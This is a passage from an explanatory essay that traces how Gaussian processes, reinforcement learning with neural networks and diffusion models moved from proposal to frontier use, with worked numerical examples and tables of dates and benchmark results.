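where I is the identity matrix. With a single observation, this is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a thermometer at the start of a road reads 2 degrees above the regional average, with an error variance of 0.25, and the kernel for two places d kilometres apart is e^(−d²/2). One kilometre along the road, the kernel value is 0.607. The predicted temperature is 0.607 × 2 / 1.25 = 0.97 degrees above average, and the variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.25 = 0.71, a standard deviation of 0.84 degrees. Three kilometres along, the prediction is only 0.02 degrees above average and the standard deviation is back to almost exactly 1, its value before the measurement. The model becomes less certain as it moves away from its data, which is what makes it attractive to people who want calibrated predictions.

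Gaussian processes are closely related to neural networks. In work published in 1996, the statistician Radford Neal considered a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Its output is the sum of independent contributions from the hidden units. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows, provided that each contribution shrinks accordingly. The outputs at several inputs likewise approach a joint normal distribution, so an infinitely wide network of this kind is a Gaussian process. Its kernel for two inputs is the average, over random hidden units, of the product of a unit's responses to them.

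Also in 1996, Christopher Williams and Carl Rasmussen showed that a Gaussian process could predict numbers from data directly, without the network. The drawback is that the hidden features in Neal's infinite network stay random, and the data affect only how the network combines them. In the 1986 family-tree network, the hidden units had come to represent nationality and generation.

### The cost of an exact posterior

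The formulas require solving n equations in n unknowns. The standard method takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². If 10,000 observations take one second, a million would take the same computer a million seconds, or almost 12 days, and training repeats the calculation for each new setting of the kernel. Memory runs out sooner, because for a million observations K has 10¹² entries, which fill 8 terabytes in double precision. For years these limits restricted exact Gaussian processes to about 10,000 observations. Larger problems needed approximations, such as summarising the data with a few hundred representative points.

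In *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019) trained on more than a million data points without storing all of K at once. They used conjugate gradients, a method that starts with a guess at the solution and improves it by repeatedly multiplying K by a list of numbers. Their program, which divided the work among eight graphics cards, calculated a block of K's rows, multiplied it, discarded it and went on to the next, so memory use grew only in proportion to n. On 1,311,539 records of household electricity use, training took 72 minutes, and preparing the model to make predictions took another 3.4 hours.

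Wang and colleagues compared the exact method with two popular approximations on 12 datasets. The exact method had the lowest average error on ten, but it was best on only five when scored on the probabilities it assigned to the right answers. The posterior is exact only for the assumed kernel and noise, so the probabilities can be poor if those fit the data badly. On the electricity data, for example, Wang and colleagues had to set a minimum noise level to keep the calculation stable, and the one approximation they could run there gave better probabilities.

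The result did not bring Gaussian processes to the frontier either. All 12 datasets were tables of numbers, with at most 385 inputs per record, not photographs, speech or text. A million examples was roughly the size of the ImageNet training set seven years earlier. Each multiplication by K still takes time proportional to n², so it takes a hundred times as long with ten times the data, while one training pass of a neural network takes only ten times as long. Classification also requires approximation again, because the exact formula assumes normally distributed errors, which class labels do not have.

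More hardware has since raised the limit tenfold. In *gp2Scale*, Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025) used kernels that return exactly zero for many pairs of observations, which makes the equations much quicker to solve. They fitted a model to 10 million temperature readings from across the United States on 1,024 data-centre graphics cards. They estimate that a full run would take about a week, about as long as AlexNet needed on two gaming cards. Their partly trained model had an average error of 2.851, compared with 2.860 for the best approximation.

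Noack and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, asking only whether each digit was a 5. They measured the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, which is zero for a perfect forecaster. The Gaussian process scored 0.018 and the best approximation 0.033. Cireşan's 2010 network misread 35 digits in 10,000. Even if every mistake had involved a 5 and the network had given every answer with complete certainty, it would have scored 0.0035 on this measure.

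### Niche success

Gaussian processes do best when observations are few and each is slow or expensive to obtain, as in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a system by testing it. A chemist might fit a Gaussian process to 20 past reactions and get a predicted yield of 70% for one recipe, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 65% for another, with a standard deviation of 10. A common rule is to add the standard deviation to the mean and try the recipe with the highest total. The totals are 72 and 75, so the chemist tries the second recipe, which has a lower predicted yield but could turn out much better. The rule depends on the uncertainty estimate, and with only 20 observations the computation is negligible despite its cubic growth. Bayesian optimisation remained a standard use of Gaussian processes in 2025 and 2026. Noack and colleagues also list climate modelling,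 mapping, the search for new materials and laboratories that select experiments automatically.

The method is mature for the chemist's purposes and has kept its niche for decades. A neural network trained on 20 reactions would probably be no improvement. But this success is weak evidence that the method could compete with leading AI systems, which learn from enormous collections of text and images. A guardrail for such systems would have to judge open-ended outputs, which is much closer to what those systems do than to the chemist's task. Developers sometimes use Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings of neural networks, but this does not count as frontier use because the optimiser is not part of the resulting system. Gaussian processes are therefore a censored case, with no frontier use 30 years after the 1996 proposal. The wait would be about twice as long if counted from kriging,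 a form of the same calculation that geologists have used since the 1960s.

The SVM's dates also depend on the task. In document classification, the classifier was essentially the whole system, so the SVM's first win also put it at the frontier. Boser and colleagues proposed the SVM in 1992 by combining kernels with maximum-margin classification, although both ideas already existed in the mid-1960s. A list of these dates compiled in 2005 would have shown SVMs succeeding after six years and neural networks still without a clear win after 19.

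| Method and task | Proposal | First win | Frontier use | Years from proposal to frontier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, sorting documents | 1992 | 1998 | 1998 | 6 |
| SVM, recognising photographs | 1992 | by 2007 | by 2007, until 2012 | at most 15 |
| Gaussian process | 1996 | none by 2026 | none by 2026 | at least 30 |

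## Reinforcement learning with neural networks

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, became widely useful when combined with neural networks, whereas kernel methods competed with them. A backgammon program combined reinforcement learning with a neural network in 1992 and soon played almost as well as the best human players. The combination had no comparable success on other well-known tasks until 2013, and it became part of the leading general-purpose systems only in 2022, as an extra stage in training language models.

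### Learning from reward

A reward in reinforcement learning is only a number. Unlike the label on a photograph, it doesn't give the right answer, and it may arrive long after the action that earned it. For example, someone who loses a chess game on move 60 may have made the decisive mistake on move 20.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, handles the delay by estimating a value for every action in every state. Q(s, a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. After each action, the program corrects its estimate:

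new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner at the kitchen door estimates the value of turning left as 2 points. It turns left, picks up dirt worth 1 point and ends up in the hall, where its best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The old estimate was 3.5 below the target, so the new one is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. If turning left is now the best action at the door, its higher value will also raise the estimate for whatever move brings the robot to the door, and then the estimates for earlier moves. The robot must sometimes act at random, because it learns nothing about actions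 it never tries.

A program can keep these values in a table if the problem has few states. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so a program has to estimate the values of positions it has never seen, which a neural network can do.

### TD-Gammon

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a neural network with reinforcement learning at IBM. His program, TD-Gammon, used a relative of Q-learning that moves its estimate of each position's value towards its estimate for the next position. Reinforcement learning and backpropagation were both older, but this was the first paper in which they worked together on a complex task, so we count it as the paradigm's proposal.

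*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes training a network that played both sides and always chose the move that led to the position it rated highest. Its weights started out random, so early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. At the end of each game, training used the actual result in place of the next estimate. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units and no built-in knowledge of strategy played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the new network's inputs, it became far stronger than any previous program.

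TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and a single point over 40 games with a later version. Because backgammon depends partly on dice, 40 games are too few to show that the program equaled its opponents, but a former world champion estimated that the best earlier commercial program would have lost about 0.66 points per game against such players. For 30 years, experts had played a risky move on some opening rolls. TD-Gammon's analysis rated the move as inferior, and by 1995 it had almost vanished from tournaments.

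### Two decades without a sequel

Backgammon turned out to be unusually easy to learn this way. The dice push a program into many different positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays only against itself may see a narrow range of positions and settle on a poor strategy that works against itself. Dice also make the chance of winning change gradually between similar positions, which makes that chance easier for a network to learn. Because pieces move backwards only when an opponent hits them, even games played with random moves end and produce a reward.

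Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder for another reason. A backgammon program can play better than a human beginner by adding up simple judgements, such as a penalty for each exposed piece. The value of a piece in chess or Go depends much more on the pieces around it.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that early attempts to apply the method to chess, Go and draughts did less well. Many researchers concluded that it worked only in backgammon. Theorists also showed in the 1990s that when a neural network supplies the estimates in Q-learning, they can diverge, moving further and further from the true values. Most of the field turned to linear functions of hand-designed features, which, like SVMs, had better mathematical guarantees.

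### Atari

Mnih and colleagues, at the London company DeepMind, returned to neural networks a year after AlexNet. They trained convolutional networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Each network took in the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output a Q value for each joystick action. The images were square because the team used AlexNet's graphics-card code, which required square inputs. The team trained a separate network for each game on 10 million frames, using the same design for all seven.

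| Game | Best earlier reinforcement learning | Atari network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The earlier methods in the table used linear functions and features hand-designed for Atari games. The network beat them in every game, though a method based on simulated evolution did better in Space Invaders. The network also beat the human expert in three games but was far behind in three others, which require longer plans.

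*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reported a larger test, on 49 games. The network trained on 50 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play, while a professional games tester practised each for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester 100%, the network reached at least 75% in 29 games. It outscored the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in 43. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, it did about as well as random play.

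One of two techniques that kept the training stable was a replay memory. The team stored the last million frames in it and trained the network on random samples, which mixed old situations with new ones. Without replay, the network would train on consecutive frames, which are nearly identical, and its own choices would determine which situations it trained on. If it preferred to move left, for example, it would train mostly on situations at the left of the screen. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

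The 2015 system also had a target network. The target in the Q-learning update contains the network's own estimate of the next state, so a correction that raises one value often raises the target as well, and both can keep rising. Mnih and colleagues calculated the targets with a copy of the network whose weights they held fixed for many updates before refreshing them.

Long-Ji Lin had described replay by 1993, the year after the TD-Gammon paper. Deep networks made more difference than replay. When Mnih and colleagues kept replay and the target network but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, scores fell sharply in all five games they tried. Most of the 21 years between TD-Gammon and the first Atari result therefore seem to come from the same delay that held back image recognition, so the two cases are not independent evidence of how long a new paradigm takes.

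### Go

Go programs had never come close to the best players, mainly because nobody could write a good rule for judging a position. DeepMind began building AlphaGo by training a 13-layer network on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves from games it had won. A second network learned to judge positions by predicting the winner. During a match, a search program used both networks to decide which continuations to explore and how good they were.

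*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al.) reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. It also beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, a result experts had expected to take at least another ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, without human games. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that it needed about 5 million games to surpass AlphaGo. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos noted that this was far more than Lee Sedol had played to become a champion. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would finish about 110,000.

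### The doubts of 2017 and 2018

A simulator can easily produce millions of games, but few practical problems come with a good simulator. Irpan (2018), who worked on the method at Google, collected the evidence against it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Rainbow, then one of the best Atari systems, needed 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 games matched the human level, whereas most people learn such a game in minutes. The 2015 system had not reached a human-level median after 200 million frames.

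Training was also unreliable. Irpan ran the same program ten times on a simple task, balancing a simulated pendulum, and changed only the random numbers. Three runs failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, by Peter Henderson and colleagues, had already shown that multiplying all rewards by a constant could change the results considerably, and so could switching to another programmer's version of the same algorithm. Researchers often reported the average of five runs. The paper showed that two sets of five runs of the same program could appear to differ significantly if someone chose them carefully, so some published improvements may have been luck.

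Choosing rewards was also a problem. Researchers at Salesforce trained a program to write summaries and rewarded it with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with one written by a person. The program got the highest ROUGE score of the models they tested, but its summaries were choppy and sometimes barely readable, and Salesforce chose a different model. Irpan looked for practical uses of reinforcement learning with deep networks and found only two he was confident about, both at Google. When people asked him whether it could solve their problem, he said no, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time.

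Two years later, Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* replied that new algorithms had dealt with most of these problems. Progress on Atari was fast. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 system that succeeded in 57 games, including games at which earlier programs had failed. In 2021 EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, exceeded the human median on 26 games after two hours of play per game. That is about a fortieth of Rainbow's 83 hours, though on fewer games.

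These results were still in games, so they did more to address the complaint about how much data reinforcement learning needed than the one about its usefulness. Irpan's proposed solution was to use another method for most of the learning and reinforcement learning only for the final adjustments. AlphaGo had already been trained this way, starting from human games. Language models soon provided a much more general starting point.

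### Learning from human preferences

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. This training, called pretraining, uses a large part of the public internet and gives the model a wide range of knowledge and skills. But a model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions well. If a user asks for advice, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. No formula defines a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning had no obvious reward to use.

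In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to learn the reward from people. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Whenever someone chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as its reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Irpan noted that the learned reward could work better than the original hand-written one.

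OpenAI applied the idea to summaries in 2020, using human comparisons instead of ROUGE. This time, readers preferred the program's summaries of online posts to those the posts' writers had supplied.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, extended preference training to requests of all kinds. It started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and these rankings trained a reward model. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original model made it harder to earn a high score with strange text. Raters preferred the resulting answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights, less than a hundredth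 of GPT-3's size. Imitation accounted for some of this gain, and reinforcement learning improved the answers further.

InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's business customers, and ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, reached the public in November 2022. Reinforcement learning was now part of the leading general-purpose systems. Christiano and colleagues had published preference training five years earlier. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* credits the InstructGPT paper with proposing the technique, which leaves out this delay.

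### Learning from checkable answers

Human judgements are expensive, and people can prefer a wrong answer that sounds convincing. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If one of four attempts is correct and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below it. Training therefore makes every step of the correct solution more likely and every step of the others less likely.

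OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish enough about o1's training to show how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

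The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the required format. The share of problems solved on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The output of this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, often mixed languages and was hard to read. The company therefore began the training of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%, with a small set of readable solutions.

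The starting model mattered a lot. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a much smaller pretrained model, with 32 billion weights, the model reached only 47%. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but a network with random weights would almost never solve it. Pretraining thus removed much of the difficulty that had made reinforcement learning so slow in Irpan's examples.

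Both forms of training remained standard in 2026. Developers of the leading language models pretrain them on text and then use reinforcement learning to make them more helpful, better at reasoning and able to carry out long tasks with software tools. Bengio objects to the reinforcement learning on safety grounds more than to any other part of the training.

### Joining the incumbent

Reinforcement learning came into general use as an addition to pretraining, not a replacement for it. For InstructGPT, it took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3, because it only had to improve a model that already worked and could build on what that model had learned from text. Once a strong pretrained model existed, the next step came quickly. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and InstructGPT about 19 months later.

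The Freethink essay explains the sequence in terms of data, much as Wissner-Gross did for earlier results. It argues that preference training mattered because it let models learn from human judgements, and reasoning training because it let them learn from automatic checkers. It even suggests that the choice of method hardly matters. But human judgements were available long before 2022. They became so valuable because pretrained models could by then write answers worth comparing, and reinforcement learning could use the comparisons to improve those answers.

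Combining a method with neural networks does not always bring it to the frontier. Researchers have placed Gaussian processes on top of neural networks since the mid-2010s, but the leading systems do not use that combination. Reinforcement learning added something that pretraining lacked, a way to train for good answers when the only feedback is a score. A Bayesian method that added an equally valuable ability to pretrained networks might spread as quickly, but this precedent gives little reason to expect the same of a method that had to replace pretraining.

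Reinforcement learning for language models adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, whereas TD-Gammon learned the values of positions. Treating these two branches as separate paradigms would make little difference to the starting date, because the basic algorithm for adjusting the probabilities in a neural network was also published in 1992.

| Task | First win | Frontier use | Years from proposal to frontier use |
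|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1992 | 1992 | 0 |
| Atari games | 2013 | 2013 | 21 |
| Go | 2016 | 2016 | 24 |
| Answering general requests | 2022 | 2022 | 30 |
| Mathematical reasoning in language models | 2024 | 2024 | 32 |

The most suitable dates for comparison with other paradigms are 1992 for the proposal, 2013 for the first win and 2022 for frontier use. The Atari benchmark was still new in 2013, so a stricter reader might date the first win to the 49-game test in 2015 or to AlphaGo in 2016, but that would not change the 30 years between the proposal and frontier use.

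## Diffusion models for images and for text

Diffusion models create images by starting with random noise and removing it little by little. The first paper appeared in 2015, and by 2022 they were the leading image generators. That took seven years, while backpropagation took 28 to reach the frontier for photographs and reinforcement learning took 30 for general requests. Researchers have since applied diffusion to text, where it competes with language models that write one word after another. By late 2026 it had beaten them on speed but not on quality. This slower progress is a more useful precedent for Scientist AI than the progress of image diffusion, because text diffusion keeps the familiar network and mainly changes the training objective, as Scientist AI would.

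### Learning to remove noise

Training starts by spoiling real images. Let x₀ be the original value of a pixel and ε a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After t stages of added noise, the pixel's value is

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

The number aₜ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0, so the original fades as the noise takes over. The best-known version, from 2020, has 1,000 stages, and at the last one the formula multiplies the original by only 0.006. Training then repeats four steps:

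1. Pick a real image and a stage t at random.
2. Draw a value of ε for every pixel and calculate the noisy image. The formula goes straight to stage t, so the program can skip the stages before it.
3. Give the network the noisy image and the stage number, and have it estimate the noise in each pixel. Call the estimate ε̂.
4. Adjust the weights by backpropagation to reduce (ε − ε̂)², averaged over the pixels.

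Suppose every image is a single pixel, and half of the images are black (−1) and half white (1). At a stage where aₜ = 0.64, the formula multiplies the original by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. A white pixel with ε = −0.5 becomes 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The network receives only the 0.5, which could also have come from a black pixel with noise of 2.17, a much rarer draw. The posterior probability of white is therefore 90%. To minimise the average squared error, the network must output the mean of the two possible noise values, weighted by their probabilities, which is −0.239. The squared error here is (−0.5 + 0.239)² = 0.068. The network learns these averages without being given the probabilities, because the averages minimise the objective, so a well-trained diffusion model approximates a posterior over clean images.

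To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards through the stages. Suppose it reaches a value of 0.5 at the stage above. Subtracting the estimated noise of −0.239 gives an estimate of the clean pixel, (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.239) / 0.8 = 0.804. This is a light grey, which never occurs in the data, so the program mixes the estimated noise back in at the strength of a less noisy stage. If the multipliers at that stage are 0.96 and 0.28, the pixel becomes 0.96 × 0.804 − 0.28 × 0.239 = 0.705. A value of 0.705 with so little noise almost certainly comes from a white pixel, so the next estimate of the clean pixel is 1.00, and the program has made a white image. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step.

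Removing all the noise in one step would not work. Pure noise contains no information about the image, so the best estimate is the average of all the training images, which here is a medium grey. Working in stages lets the program form the broad shapes first and the details later, but it has to run the network dozens or hundreds of times for each image.

### Adversarial networks and the image score

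The incumbent was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into images, and the second is trained to distinguish these from real photographs. Once trained, a GAN makes an image in a single run. But the training is unstable, and the first network often ends up producing only a narrow range of images that the second misclassifies as real.

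Researchers compare image generators mainly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. An image classifier converts each picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. The score then measures how far the distribution of these numbers for generated images lies from the distribution for real ones. With one number per picture instead of 2,048, it would be

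FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

If the real pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Lower scores are better. The second term penalises a generator whose pictures vary too little, such as one that makes beautiful pictures of only one breed of dog. The score depends on which features the classifier detects, and it can fail to reflect faults that people notice at once, such as a hand with six fingers.

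### From 2015 to the win over GANs

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the first diffusion model in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They took the idea from the physics of diffusion, in which a drop of ink spreads through water until its shape is lost. Their model learned to generate handwritten digits and textures, but the small colour photographs it generated were indistinct, and few researchers followed up the work.

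Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, at Stanford, reached a similar method from a different starting point in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019). Their network learned in which direction to change a noisy image to make it more probable, which is the same as estimating the noise, apart from a scaling factor. To generate an image, they took 100 small steps at each of ten noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, they got an FID of 25.3, close to the 21.7 of a good GAN from the year before.

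Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, at Berkeley, combined the two lines of work in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They used the formula and the squared error above with a larger, more modern network, and reduced the FID on CIFAR-10 to 3.17, about level with the best GANs. GANs still did better on larger photographs of bedrooms and churches.

In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI reported a clear win for diffusion models in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They generated pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet categories at several sizes and compared them with pictures from BigGAN-deep, then the leading GAN for this task.

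| Image width in pixels | FID, BigGAN-deep | FID, diffusion | FID, diffusion with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 |
| 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 |
| 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 |

Guidance accounted for most of diffusion's advantage. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier to recognise objects in noisy images. At each step of generation, they adjusted the picture slightly to make the classifier more confident of the requested category. This makes objects clearer but reduces variety. Without guidance, diffusion would have lost at the two larger sizes. The narrow margin at 512 pixels widened when they generated a small picture and enlarged it with a second diffusion model, which lowered the FID to 3.85.

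Public systems followed within about a year. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and opened it to everyone that September. The first DALL·E had built its pictures piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. In OpenAI's tests, people found DALL·E 2's pictures more realistic than the first version's in 89% of comparisons. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a good gaming graphics card. It needed relatively little computing power because it added and removed noise in a compressed version of the image. A picture 512 pixels square has 786,432 colour values, 48 times as many as the 16,384 numbers in its compressed version.

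### Why the wait was quiet and the end fast

GANs improved so quickly after 2014 that researchers had little reason to try other methods. Diffusion models at the time needed 1,000 runs of a network to make one vague picture, while a GAN could make a sharp one in a single run. In 2020, Ho and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no one had yet shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples.

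The method also lacked a good training objective. The 2015 paper had derived one from probability theory that gives each stage a particular weight. The simplified loss weights all stages equally, which shifts training towards the noisier and harder ones. Ho and colleagues trained their network both ways, and the FID on CIFAR-10 was better with equal weights (3.17) than with the theoretical ones (13.5). The network design mattered too. They used a U-Net, which other researchers had invented in 2015 for medical images, and added attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another and became popular after 2017.

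Computing power was probably not the main obstacle, unlike in the long wait for backpropagation. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on eight of Google's processor cores. On hardware a tenth as fast, it would have taken less than five days. So diffusion models had lacked a better loss, a better network and someone who thought the combination worth trying. A determined group might have found that loss and network two or three years earlier.

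By 2020, much of what diffusion needed for its next stage already existed. The simplified loss is an ordinary squared error with no opposing objective, so training is stable and larger networks reliably produce better pictures. Companies had the processors, and other projects had collected hundreds of millions of captioned images and trained networks to interpret the captions. Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of GPU time, which Stability AI could pay for. Like reinforcement learning after GPT-3, diffusion progressed quickly once it could use resources that others had created for other purposes.

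### Hiding words instead of blurring pixels

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict the next token from all the earlier ones, add it to the text and run again. A text of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 runs. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), this wastes hardware when a model serves only a few users, because the chip spends far more time fetching the weights from memory than calculating with them. If a model filled in many tokens per run, the chip could do much more calculation each time it fetched the weights.

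Diffusion offers a way to do that, but a word has no brightness value to add noise to. Some researchers turned tokens into lists of numbers, added noise to those, and rounded the results back to the nearest token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, this process often drifts to numbers that don't correspond to any word, and rounding them then produces incoherent text.

Masked diffusion replaces the noise with blanks. At noise level t, between 0 and 1, the program hides each token with probability t, and the network estimates the probability of every possible token for every blank. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, give the usual loss as

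loss = average of (1/t) × (sum of −log p over the hidden tokens)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon" and suppose that, at t = 0.4, the program hides "ferry" and "noon". If the network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30, and dividing by 0.4 gives 5.76. The division makes up for the smaller number of blanks at low noise levels. Google's language model BERT had learned in a similar way in 2018, with about 15% of the tokens hidden. A diffusion model practises with every share up to 100%, so it can start from a page that is entirely blank.

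To generate text, the program gives the network a row of blanks, keeps the tokens to which the network assigns the highest probability, and runs it again to fill in more. Keeping several tokens per run saves time but causes a new kind of mistake, because the program picks those tokens independently. Suppose a sentence ends in two blanks, and "Hong Kong" and "Sri Lanka" are equally likely. The first blank is equally likely to be "Hong" or "Sri", and the second "Kong" or "Lanka", so half the time the program writes "Hong Lanka" or "Sri Kong". Filling in one blank per run avoids this but is slower.

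A text diffusion model uses nearly the same network as an ordinary language model. Both are usually transformers, the design behind almost all language models since 2018. Google DeepMind could load DiffusionGemma's trained weights back into the original autoregressive design and have it write one token at a time.

### Text diffusion from 2021 to 2025

Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google introduced masked diffusion for text in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (2021). The 2015 paper had already applied diffusion to strings of zeros and ones, but Austin and colleagues were the first to make a recognisable language model this way. Their best diffusion model had a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among) of 76.9 on a standard collection of news sentences, compared with 43.6 for an autoregressive transformer. In 2024 Subham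 Sahoo and colleagues used a simpler loss and better training to narrow the gap on the same collection, with a perplexity of 27.0 for diffusion and 22.3 for the autoregressive model.

LLaDA, which researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group published in February 2025, was the first large test. It had 8 billion weights and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, it answered 65.9% of questions correctly. Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, got 65.4%. This showed that a diffusion model could acquire wide knowledge, but Llama 3 was ten months old by then, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had already scored 74.2% with 7 billion weights.

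Two companies then used diffusion to generate text faster. Inception, which Ermon had co-founded, launched its Mercury models for programming in February 2025. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the smaller model at 1,109 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre graphics card. That was up to ten times as fast as speed-optimized autoregressive models of comparable quality. In May, Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion at 1,479 tokens per second. It nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Google's cheapest model, on a test of short programs (89.6% against 90.2%) but fell well behind on graduate-level science questions (40.4% against 56.5%).

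### Quality and speed in late 2026

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, gives the fairest comparison because it has an autoregressive counterpart, Gemma 4. Google DeepMind took Gemma 4's roughly 25 billion finished weights and retrained them to fill in noisy blocks of 256 tokens. The noise consists of random tokens instead of blanks, so the model can still correct a word it filled in earlier in the same block. It takes about 12 passes on average to finish a block and writes roughly 1,500 tokens per second on one H100.

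On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, DiffusionGemma scored 77.6% and Gemma 4 scored 82.6%, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, which also lists their scores on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The gap there was much wider, 69.1% against 88.3%. A smaller outside test in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found hardly any difference on school arithmetic and simple factual questions. Diffusion seems to reduce accuracy a little on easy tasks and a lot on long chains of reasoning, where one inconsistent step can make the answer wrong. Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), recommends the standard Gemma 4 to anyone who needs the highest quality.

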